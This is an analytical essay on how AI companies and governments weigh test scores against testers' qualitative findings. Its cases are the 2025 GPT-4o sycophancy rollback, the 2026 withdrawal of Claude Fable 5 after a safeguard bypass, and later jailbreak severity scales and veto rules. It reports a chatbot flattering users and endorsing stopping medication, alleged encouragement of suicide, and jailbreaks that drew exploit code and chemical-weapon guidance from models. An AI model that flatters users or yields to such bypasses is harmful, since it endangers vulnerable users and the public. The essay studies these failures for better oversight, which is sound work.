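The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists reports of more dangerous replies, such as one endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

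OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers. OpenAI disclosed their doubts in its longer post of 2 May, where it described the launch as "the wrong call". It wrote that the qualitative assessments "were hinting at something important" and had picked up a blind spot in its other tests.

### Competing explanations

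This looks like the third route to crowding out, in which decision-makers read a finding and discount it. In this case, they have even said which favourable evidence persuaded them. But several other explanations fit the same facts.

One is that OpenAI lacked a score for sycophancy. Its release process didn't test for it, although its rules for model behavior prohibited it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A bad result might have stopped the update without anyone having to trust the testers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's main conclusion was that it urgently needed these tests. But the lack of a test also made the testers' doubts more valuable, because no other evidence covered how the update behaved with users, and good scores on other subjects were a poor reason to set those doubts aside.

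The decisive numbers also measured users' approval rather than safety. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A flattering model should do well on all of them, so a good result was no evidence against sycophancy and may have been weak evidence for it. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs ratings before using such ratings to judge it. Choosing the most popular of several candidates increased the risk of sycophancy, since that candidate may well be the one that flatters most.

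If OpenAI mainly wanted a popular product, it may have mattered little that the evidence was a percentage; a thousand enthusiastic letters could have been just as persuasive. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team. In October 2025, after OpenAI had introduced a safer model, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

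In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagrees that engagement was the motive and blames errors in training and evaluation. He reports that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies aren't thinking about keeping users hooked. In his view, AI researchers habitually trust measurements over gut feelings, and when a release passes on the order of hundreds of checks, it's easy to forget what nobody checked. This is close to the crowding-out argument. Both accounts of motive may be right, since the people who train a model and the people who run the product can want different things.

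How much weight the doubts deserved depends on what the testers said. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Lambert points out that new models often behave oddly and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong. A company that stopped every release that felt odd might therefore release very few models.

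Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that this team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the problem before the launch, and the decision-makers either discounted the warning or received a vaguer version of it, much as the memo on version B was reduced to "some concerns". OpenAI had a reason to remember the doubts as vague, because ignoring a specific warning looks worse, while the employees were speaking after the update had failed and may have remembered the doubts as clearer than they were.

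Although the doubts were vague, OpenAI could have held the update for a few days and asked the testers which conversations had felt wrong. The delay would have done little harm, since ChatGPT already had a working model. By asking whether subjective flags alone justified withholding the update, OpenAI left out the option of a short delay and put the burden of proof on the testers, as NASA had done with Thiokol's engineers.

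It's also unclear how often such doubts turn out to be unfounded, because nobody has published a count. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had felt uneasy about every one, the company could have learned very little from their unease about this one. OpenAI wrote its account a week after the launch, when everyone knew which doubt had proved correct. This is also one case, and in another, in June 2026, a single finding about Claude Fable 5 overrode that model's whole test record.

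A missing test explains the rollback less well. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI therefore again put measured improvements ahead of a flaw it couldn't yet measure well, although this time it knew about the flaw and may have judged the trade worthwhile. GG's sycophancy also weakens the A/B test if users were comparing HH with GG, because GG already flattered them.

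### New tests and a promise to block launches

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B testing ...". It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions and to let volunteers try some updates early. By the end of July, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

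OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes scores from a new sycophancy test, on which lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons at length 0.040. The card has no score for the withdrawn update, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this test would have caught it.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, which makes a good result on a similar test less informative. Early A/B tests offer better evidence because they used real conversations. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists who examined GPT-5 with the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns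 over a long conversation.

In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for its handling of mental health crises. By August 2026, the system card for ChatGPT's new models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), had no separate entry for sycophancy in its table of contents. It did have one for long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which the simulated user adapts to the model's replies, roughly the test that version B lacked.

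In the self-harm conversations, 9.9% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% of the previous model's. OpenAI considered the difference statistically significant but launched the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses on these subjects in experiments with real users. It said it would investigate why the two sets of results differed.

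OpenAI designed the simulated conversations to be difficult, so the 9.9% doesn't describe ordinary use. But experiments with real users can easily miss rare harms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the old model handles 1% of those badly and the new one 3%. An experiment with 100,000 conversations on each model would produce about one bad conversation with the old model and three with the new one, too few to tell whether the new model is worse. OpenAI doesn't say how large its experiments were.

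This launch complicates the lesson of April 2025, because the unfavourable evidence was now a score and OpenAI still gave more weight to results from live users. OpenAI may trust such results over any warning from before the launch, whether the warning comes as a score or in words. In August 2026 it at least looked for the relevant harm among those users, as well as for signs that they liked the model.

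The promise to block launches on qualitative grounds is harder to verify. The nearest documented case concerns a feature rather than a model: OpenAI's planned "adult mode", which would have let ChatGPT write erotica. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed it in January 2026, arguing that it could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the protections, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had suspended the plan indefinitely by late March, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026). Besides the advisers' objections, the reasons included an error-prone system for detecting users' ages and concerns among employees and investors about social and reputational risks.

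OpenAI has since begun requiring some tests before its own staff can use its models. GPT-6 Astra had to go through what OpenAI calls "blocking alignment evaluations" before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. This requirement is a stronger barrier than OpenAI had in April 2025, but it depends on evaluations rather than on testers' unexplained doubts.

### Sycophancy in court

In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a mother alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her 24-year-old daughter Alice to end her life in July 2025, and that the April update had made the model more sycophantic. Her lawyers' first example of the changed tone dates from 21 April, three days before the rollout began, and Alice died two months after the rollback. If the allegations are true, they suggest a lasting fault in GPT-4o more than a problem limited to the four days HH was in use.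 This fits the report that GG was sycophantic too. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week before it first launched GPT-4o in 2024, which would be a case of rushed testing rather than misplaced trust in scores.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. The states present sycophancy as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If they can prove that, the favourable A/B results didn't mislead OpenAI about the update, because its goal was popularity.

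Florida had sued in June, and its complaint quotes OpenAI's own admission about GPT-4o's responses, according to PPC Land. Other companies may conclude that it's safer to publish less about their mistakes or keep testers' doubts out of writing. But legal pressure could also reveal evidence that OpenAI hasn't published. The New York attorney general's office has demanded documents on "model sycophancy" and other subjects, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. If those documents include the Slack messages from April 2025, they could show whether the testers named the problem before the launch and who read their messages.

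## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: one finding overrode the test record

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch. Weeks of testing had gone well, but the government acted on one report that researchers had got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had read what it believed was the same report and wanted to keep the model available.

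### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The company gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing. In that programme, selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find software flaws before hackers do. Fable 5's main protection against hackers was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks dangerous.

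According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside firms and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model on the market.

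Most of that record came from red teaming, so this was not simply a case of a finding overriding a score. The headline result also covered only one kind of failure. Anthropic had said at launch that it probably couldn't prevent narrower jailbreaks, which work only for particular tasks, so finding one would not contradict the record.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the safeguards that week and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the problem almost by accident, on a White House call about something else. Politico's Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, heard instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, which would mean that officials were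 already looking for problems.

On Friday, according to a source close to Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over three calls that the bypass was limited. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

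### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only minor, already known flaws, not the exploit code.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

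These comparisons are good evidence that the particular results gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. A task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to show whether the bypass would also unlock abilities that only Mythos 5 has. Testing that would require trying the bypass on tasks that the weaker models fail. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no such abilities, but it published no test of this kind.

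The company also warned about the precedent, arguing that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks and that withdrawing a model whenever someone finds one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That follows if the government's rule was that any jailbreak is enough to withdraw a model, but officials described a different rule.

### The government's case

An administration official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the level of Mythos, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On this view, a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was worse than the same bypass on another company's model because the underlying model was more dangerous. Officials were partly relying on Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model.

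Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that promptly fixing the jailbreak or pausing the model would have prevented the controls. Anthropic's side replies that officials gave no details of the threat when they set the deadline, although Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass.

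A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked and disputed only how much it mattered, so proof that it worked would not have settled the argument.

Other reported reasons had little to do with Amazon. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to Project Glasswing, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the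 NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's finding may have given some officials an opportunity to impose controls they already wanted.

Classified testing may have contributed to the alarm. On the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and named the head of the NSA as his source. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an official later said that the model had found certain flaws within hours during a testing exercise, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Another official told Defense One that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised red-team exercise (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*,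 2026).

Neither outlet reports that these tests led to the controls, though the NSA's push for controls makes a connection plausible. The tests examined Mythos's capabilities rather than Fable 5's safeguards, so officials could learn from them how bad a serious bypass would be, but not whether Amazon had found one.

Several outside specialists sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which she had received from Anthropic, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Their claim supports Anthropic on the withdrawal but contradicts its description of Mythos 5.

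### What "over 99%" measures

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which suggests that officials cared at least as much about who used the model as about how well its safeguards performed.

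Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic does not say how many cases it tried or how much they varied.

Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say that CAISI checked the 99% figure. If CAISI rated the old safeguards that highly too, the new classifier probably isn't the only reason the government changed its mind. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research.

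Much of the public evidence depends on one side's account:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard | Officials and Anthropic |
| The bypass unlocked dangerous abilities | Officials |
| Weaker models could produce the same results | Anthropic, from its own tests |
| The results were ordinary defensive work | Anthropic, and Moussouris after reading the report |
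| The new classifier blocks over 99% of cases | Anthropic |
| CAISI found the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic |

Even if the 99% figure is exactly right, it covers only one known technique, and Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise that technique, so the figure should be high. It is little evidence of how well the classifier handles methods that had not yet been reported, such as the one Trajectory Labs later used against Fable 5.1.

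A persistent attacker can also try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be far lower, since failures may cluster in a few wordings that most attackers never find. Anthropic also says that what gets through is of little use.

The figure also counts how often Fable 5 itself doesn't answer, but users may still get an answer because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code, so the new classifier may have had more effect on which model answers than on what an attacker can learn. Rerouting requests makes sense if the aim is to keep people away from Mythos-level abilities, but it would do little about the specific results in Amazon's report.

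A block rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than before, but gives no figure. If one coding request in 10,000 used the technique, and the classifier blocked 99% of those and 1% of the harmless ones, then out of a million requests it would block 99 that used the technique and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

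### Why the finding prevailed

Amazon's researchers could show officials a specific failure, whereas OpenAI's testers could say only that GPT-4o felt slightly off. People also tend to find a vivid case more persuasive when the threat seems severe, and officials saw the failure Amazon found as a threat to national security.

Severity can also be a good reason to act on thin evidence. Under the threshold rule for delaying a release, officials who thought a serious cyberattack 1,000 times as bad as a needless withdrawal should act once the probability of an attack passes about 0.1%. Thousands of hours of red teaming can hardly bring the estimated probability below that. But the rule counts only the harm that a withdrawal would prevent. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent very little, which is why Anthropic put so much effort into testing weaker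 models.

Withdrawing a model can also do harm. The experts who wrote to the government argued that taking the best defensive tools away from people who protect software was dangerous. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5.

Who delivered the finding also mattered, since Jassy could take it straight to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the warning, which made the warning easier to believe. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

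Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, but the controls applied only to Anthropic's. Officials may have considered his wider concern and decided that Mythos was a special case, or the demonstration may have distracted them from it.

There was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so Anthropic could call the finding minor and officials could call it a threat to national security. Anthropic later began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

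Politics is the hardest influence to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of its models because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection with the export controls, but a critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were motivated more by a desire to punish Anthropic than by fear of the model.

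The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against that. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI had no comparable public quarrel with the White House. But it learned of the restriction before a general launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model that people were already using.

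The case is a weaker counterexample to crowding out than it first appears, because so many motives favored the same outcome. The finding overrode the test record for officials in Washington, some of whom reportedly wanted controls already. Anthropic, which had thousands of hours of testing to draw on and a product to sell, gave more weight to the test record.

### Review before release

President Trump signed an executive order on government review of powerful models a week before Fable 5 came out. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they share it with trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order bars officials from turning it into mandatory licensing. Yet within weeks the government had shaped the release of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

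In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The administration had still not released the framework that puts the order into effect, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The question about sharing already mattered in practice by September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, although the institute had been able to test Mythos 5.

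The evidence the reviewers rely on is only partly known. The order requires national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and a model's score helps decide whether it qualifies for review. A capability score therefore helps trigger a review, much as an indicative threshold does at OpenAI. It is not public how officials then weigh a red team's findings against a developer's test results. Reviewers might never see a worrying finding about a model that scores too low to qualify.

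The government could still respond to such a discovery as it did in June, by sending the developer an export control letter. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter to Anthropic was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that lawmakers never designed for publicly available AI systems.

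## Ways to weigh scores and findings together

A shared severity scale is one way to fix the mismatch between scores and findings. Anthropic and the US government lacked one when they argued over Fable 5. A company can also describe findings in words instead of scoring them and treat them as grounds to stop a release, combine experts' estimates by a fixed method, or limit how much weight any number carries in the decision.

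### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

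| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output matches an expert's work, or speeds experts up significantly | Attackers already have tools that do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

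If the capability gain is zero, the reviewers stop there and assign CJS-0. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which they may raise but never lower. For example, they might raise it because the jailbreak has exposed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or because nobody can fix it soon.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. SecurityBrief New Zealand explains that if a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, attackers would have made a major gain. The same behavior from a model today would give them no gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw, and the jailbreak would drop to CJS-0.

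This makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw a model, for the reasons Anthropic gave about Fable 5, but it also means a level is incomplete without a date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had made the general point in February, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), that what counts as an advanced capability today may become commonplace for defenders later.

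A moving baseline can also lead companies to discount a weakness that several models share. If five companies' models all give the same dangerous help, each company can follow the rule correctly and still score its own jailbreak at zero by pointing to the other four, even though attackers can get that help from any of the five.

The scale probably wouldn't have ended the argument over Fable 5. Two weeks after the export controls, CNAS (2026), a think tank, still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested. Anthropic's tests showed weaker models producing the same results, which implies a capability gain of zero and therefore CJS-0. Officials who believed that the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities would have scored it much higher. But if they had used the scale, the two sides might have seen that they disagreed mainly about capability gain, and that further tests could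 settle the disagreement.

Adding up the axis scores is also a choice. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret technique that produces expert-level exploits for a single flaw might score 4, 0, 1 and 0, for a total of 5. A public trick that helps beginners with a few routine tasks might score 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10. That ranking is right if a point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same factor, but there is no evidence that it does. Reviewers can use their power to raise a level when they think the total is too low.

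### Who grades, and what the grade is for

The rule against lowering a level prevents a company from downgrading a result it dislikes, but the company can still choose low scores on the four axes from the start.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the draft scale but object that developers grade findings about their own models. A company that promotes its models as having withstood outside red teaming has a reason to understate a successful attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company's leaders would have to sign off on any decision to override the expert, and overrides would be counted in published statistics. Both writers have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they know the problem well and would also benefit from the reform.

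The CJS scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, with mixed results. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits it with giving vendors and regulators a common language. But the score doesn't show whether criminals are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision procedure that accounts for more of the circumstances.

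Allodi and Massacci (2014) compared CVSS scores with records of real attacks. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high score was equivalent to choosing flaws at random, and that a published demonstration exploit was a much better guide. The scores are also noisy. When Wunder and colleagues (2024) asked 59 CVSS users to re-rate flaws they had rated before, 68% gave different severity ratings.

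Jailbreak ratings will have similar problems, because the four axes don't include what the model has access to. The same technique is a nuisance in a shop's customer service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Organisations could adjust the level for their own circumstances, but Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never did so with CVSS.

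Two scales can also rate the same jailbreak differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 used in a bounty programme for AI flaws. How many developers and models a jailbreak affects makes up 40% of the score, so one that worked on every model tested would get 4 points for that alone. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 under Anthropic's draft scale if it gave attackers only what ordinary scanners already provide.

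The industry may be converging on similar ways to rate jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. However, the forum is made up of the companies whose models reviewers will be grading.

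None of these scales covers the memo on version B, which concerns distressed users rather than hackers, but a company could write a similar scale for harm to those users. A rating such as "Level 3 of 4" would carry over from memo to slide better than "some concerns about long conversations" did. The cell for version A would still be empty until someone graded A's conversations by the same rules. The company would also have to choose a baseline, because harm that A already causes is irrelevant to whether B should replace A but matters a great deal to whether the company should offer either version to people in distress.

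### Letting a finding stop a release

A severity level has no effect unless somebody has to act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, quantitative thresholds and truly independent audits. OpenAI's promise that qualitative signals can block a launch is a start, but to work, the rule also has to specify who can stop a release, for how long, and who can overrule them.

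NASA has more experience than any AI company in deciding whether to proceed despite safety concerns. The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an independent engineering authority with control over technical requirements and all waivers to them. In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching Discovery because they worried that foam could break off the fuel tank again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely that July.

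One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right. But as administrator in 2006, he heard the objections directly and took public responsibility for the decision, whereas the most senior officials in 1986 never heard about the disagreement over launching Challenger.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar procedure for ordinary paperwork, called non-concurrence. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can file a written objection. Managers have to answer it in writing, and both the objection and the answer go with the document to the official who signs it. At an AI company, this would keep anyone from cutting the testers' memo down to "Red-team concerns noted" before it reached the committee.

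Giving each tester a veto is riskier, because false alarms add up. Suppose the twelve testers work independently, and each has a 25% chance of noticing the defect in a defective version and a 5% chance of wrongly reporting it in a sound one. The veto would then block about 97% of defective versions, but also about 46% of sound ones.

| Testers needed to delay a release | Defective versions delayed | Sound versions delayed |
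|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 46% |
| Two | 84% | 12% |
| Three | 61% | 2% |

If any tester could stop a release, nearly half of all sound versions would be delayed. If, as before, one version in ten is defective and releasing it is five times as bad as a needless delay, ignoring the testers would do as much harm across 1,000 versions as 500 needless delays. Giving every tester a veto would reduce that only to about 430. Requiring two testers to agree before stopping a release would reduce it to about 186, and requiring three would reduce it to about 213.

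The best rule also depends on what a delay involves. If a short hold were enough to check each report, and were only a fifth as burdensome as a full delay, letting one tester trigger it would work about as well as requiring two. A hold also suits failures that only one tester thought to look for, because colleagues could use the time to try to reproduce the transcript.

Real testers aren't independent, and power over the schedule would change how they behave. A tester whose objection could block a hundred colleagues' launch may word it more mildly. A manager who is tired of delays may hire testers who rarely object.

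Companies may also avoid written objections for fear of lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars' warning that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". This may help explain why some reports get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If regulators required a written answer to every serious objection, a company could no longer protect itself by keeping no record.

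Three of the twelve testers reported the problem with version B, so any of the three rules would delay it. If the committee wanted to release B anyway, it would have to write down why. It might write that version A probably behaves the same way. Someone reading that would likely ask how the committee knows, and the testers could find out by testing A for a few days.

### Pooling experts' estimates

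When testing can't be done in time, the committee has to rely on estimates. Ordinary meetings are a poor way to collect them because the first speaker can influence everyone else and junior staff may defer to senior staff.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, reduces that pressure by keeping the experts anonymous. An organiser circulates their separate estimates and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over one or more further rounds. Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties.

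A Delphi study would have improved on Anthropic's February 2026 survey of 16 employees, in which the company followed up only on the more worried answers. All 16 would have seen the range of answers and the dissenters' reasons, and any of them could then have revised their answer in either direction. Ideally, the organiser would have had no stake in the result.

Delphi treats every expert alike. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know how much they know. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The experts also answer seed questions, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. An expert's weight is proportional to

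$$w = C\times I$$

where *C* is calibration, a measure of how well the stated ranges fit the true answers, and *I* is informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose two experts each give a range and a middle estimate for ten seed questions. If an expert is well calibrated, about one true answer in 20 should fall below the range, one in 20 above it, and the rest should split evenly around the middle estimate. Expert 1 has one true answer below the range, one above, and four on each side of the middle estimate. Expert 2 has three below, three above, and two on each side. Cooke's formula gives Expert 1 a calibration score of about 0.83 and Expert 2 a score of about 0.002. Confidence alone adds very little to an expert's weight. Even if Expert 2's ranges are twice as informative, Expert 1 gets more than 200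 times as much weight.

Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies that used the method. They calculated the weights from some of the seed questions and tested the pooled estimates on the rest. On an index that combines calibration and informativeness, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, though Cooke was evaluating his own method. Equal weights produced better-calibrated ranges, and Cooke's weights usually scored higher because their ranges were narrower. A committee worried about a rare disaster might reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

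Finding suitable seed questions is harder for AI than for the risks that most of these studies covered. An AI company needs questions about how models fail, and it must learn the answers soon enough to use them, while they still apply to the next model. The company could easily ask experts to predict the results of upcoming tests, but an expert who predicts benchmark results well may not be good at predicting harm.

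In one of the larger studies of expert estimates on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain safeguards. Most specialists didn't expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025.

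That mistake is a reason for caution about the specialists' other estimates, though it concerned AI progress, and they know more about epidemics. The study was still useful because it connected a test result to the harm that people care about and estimated how much each safeguard would help, which a refusal rate doesn't do. Murray and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in a small pilot for cyberattacks, giving experts results from a benchmark of hacking tasks and asking them for probabilities. In both studies, experts used the score as a starting point for their judgement.

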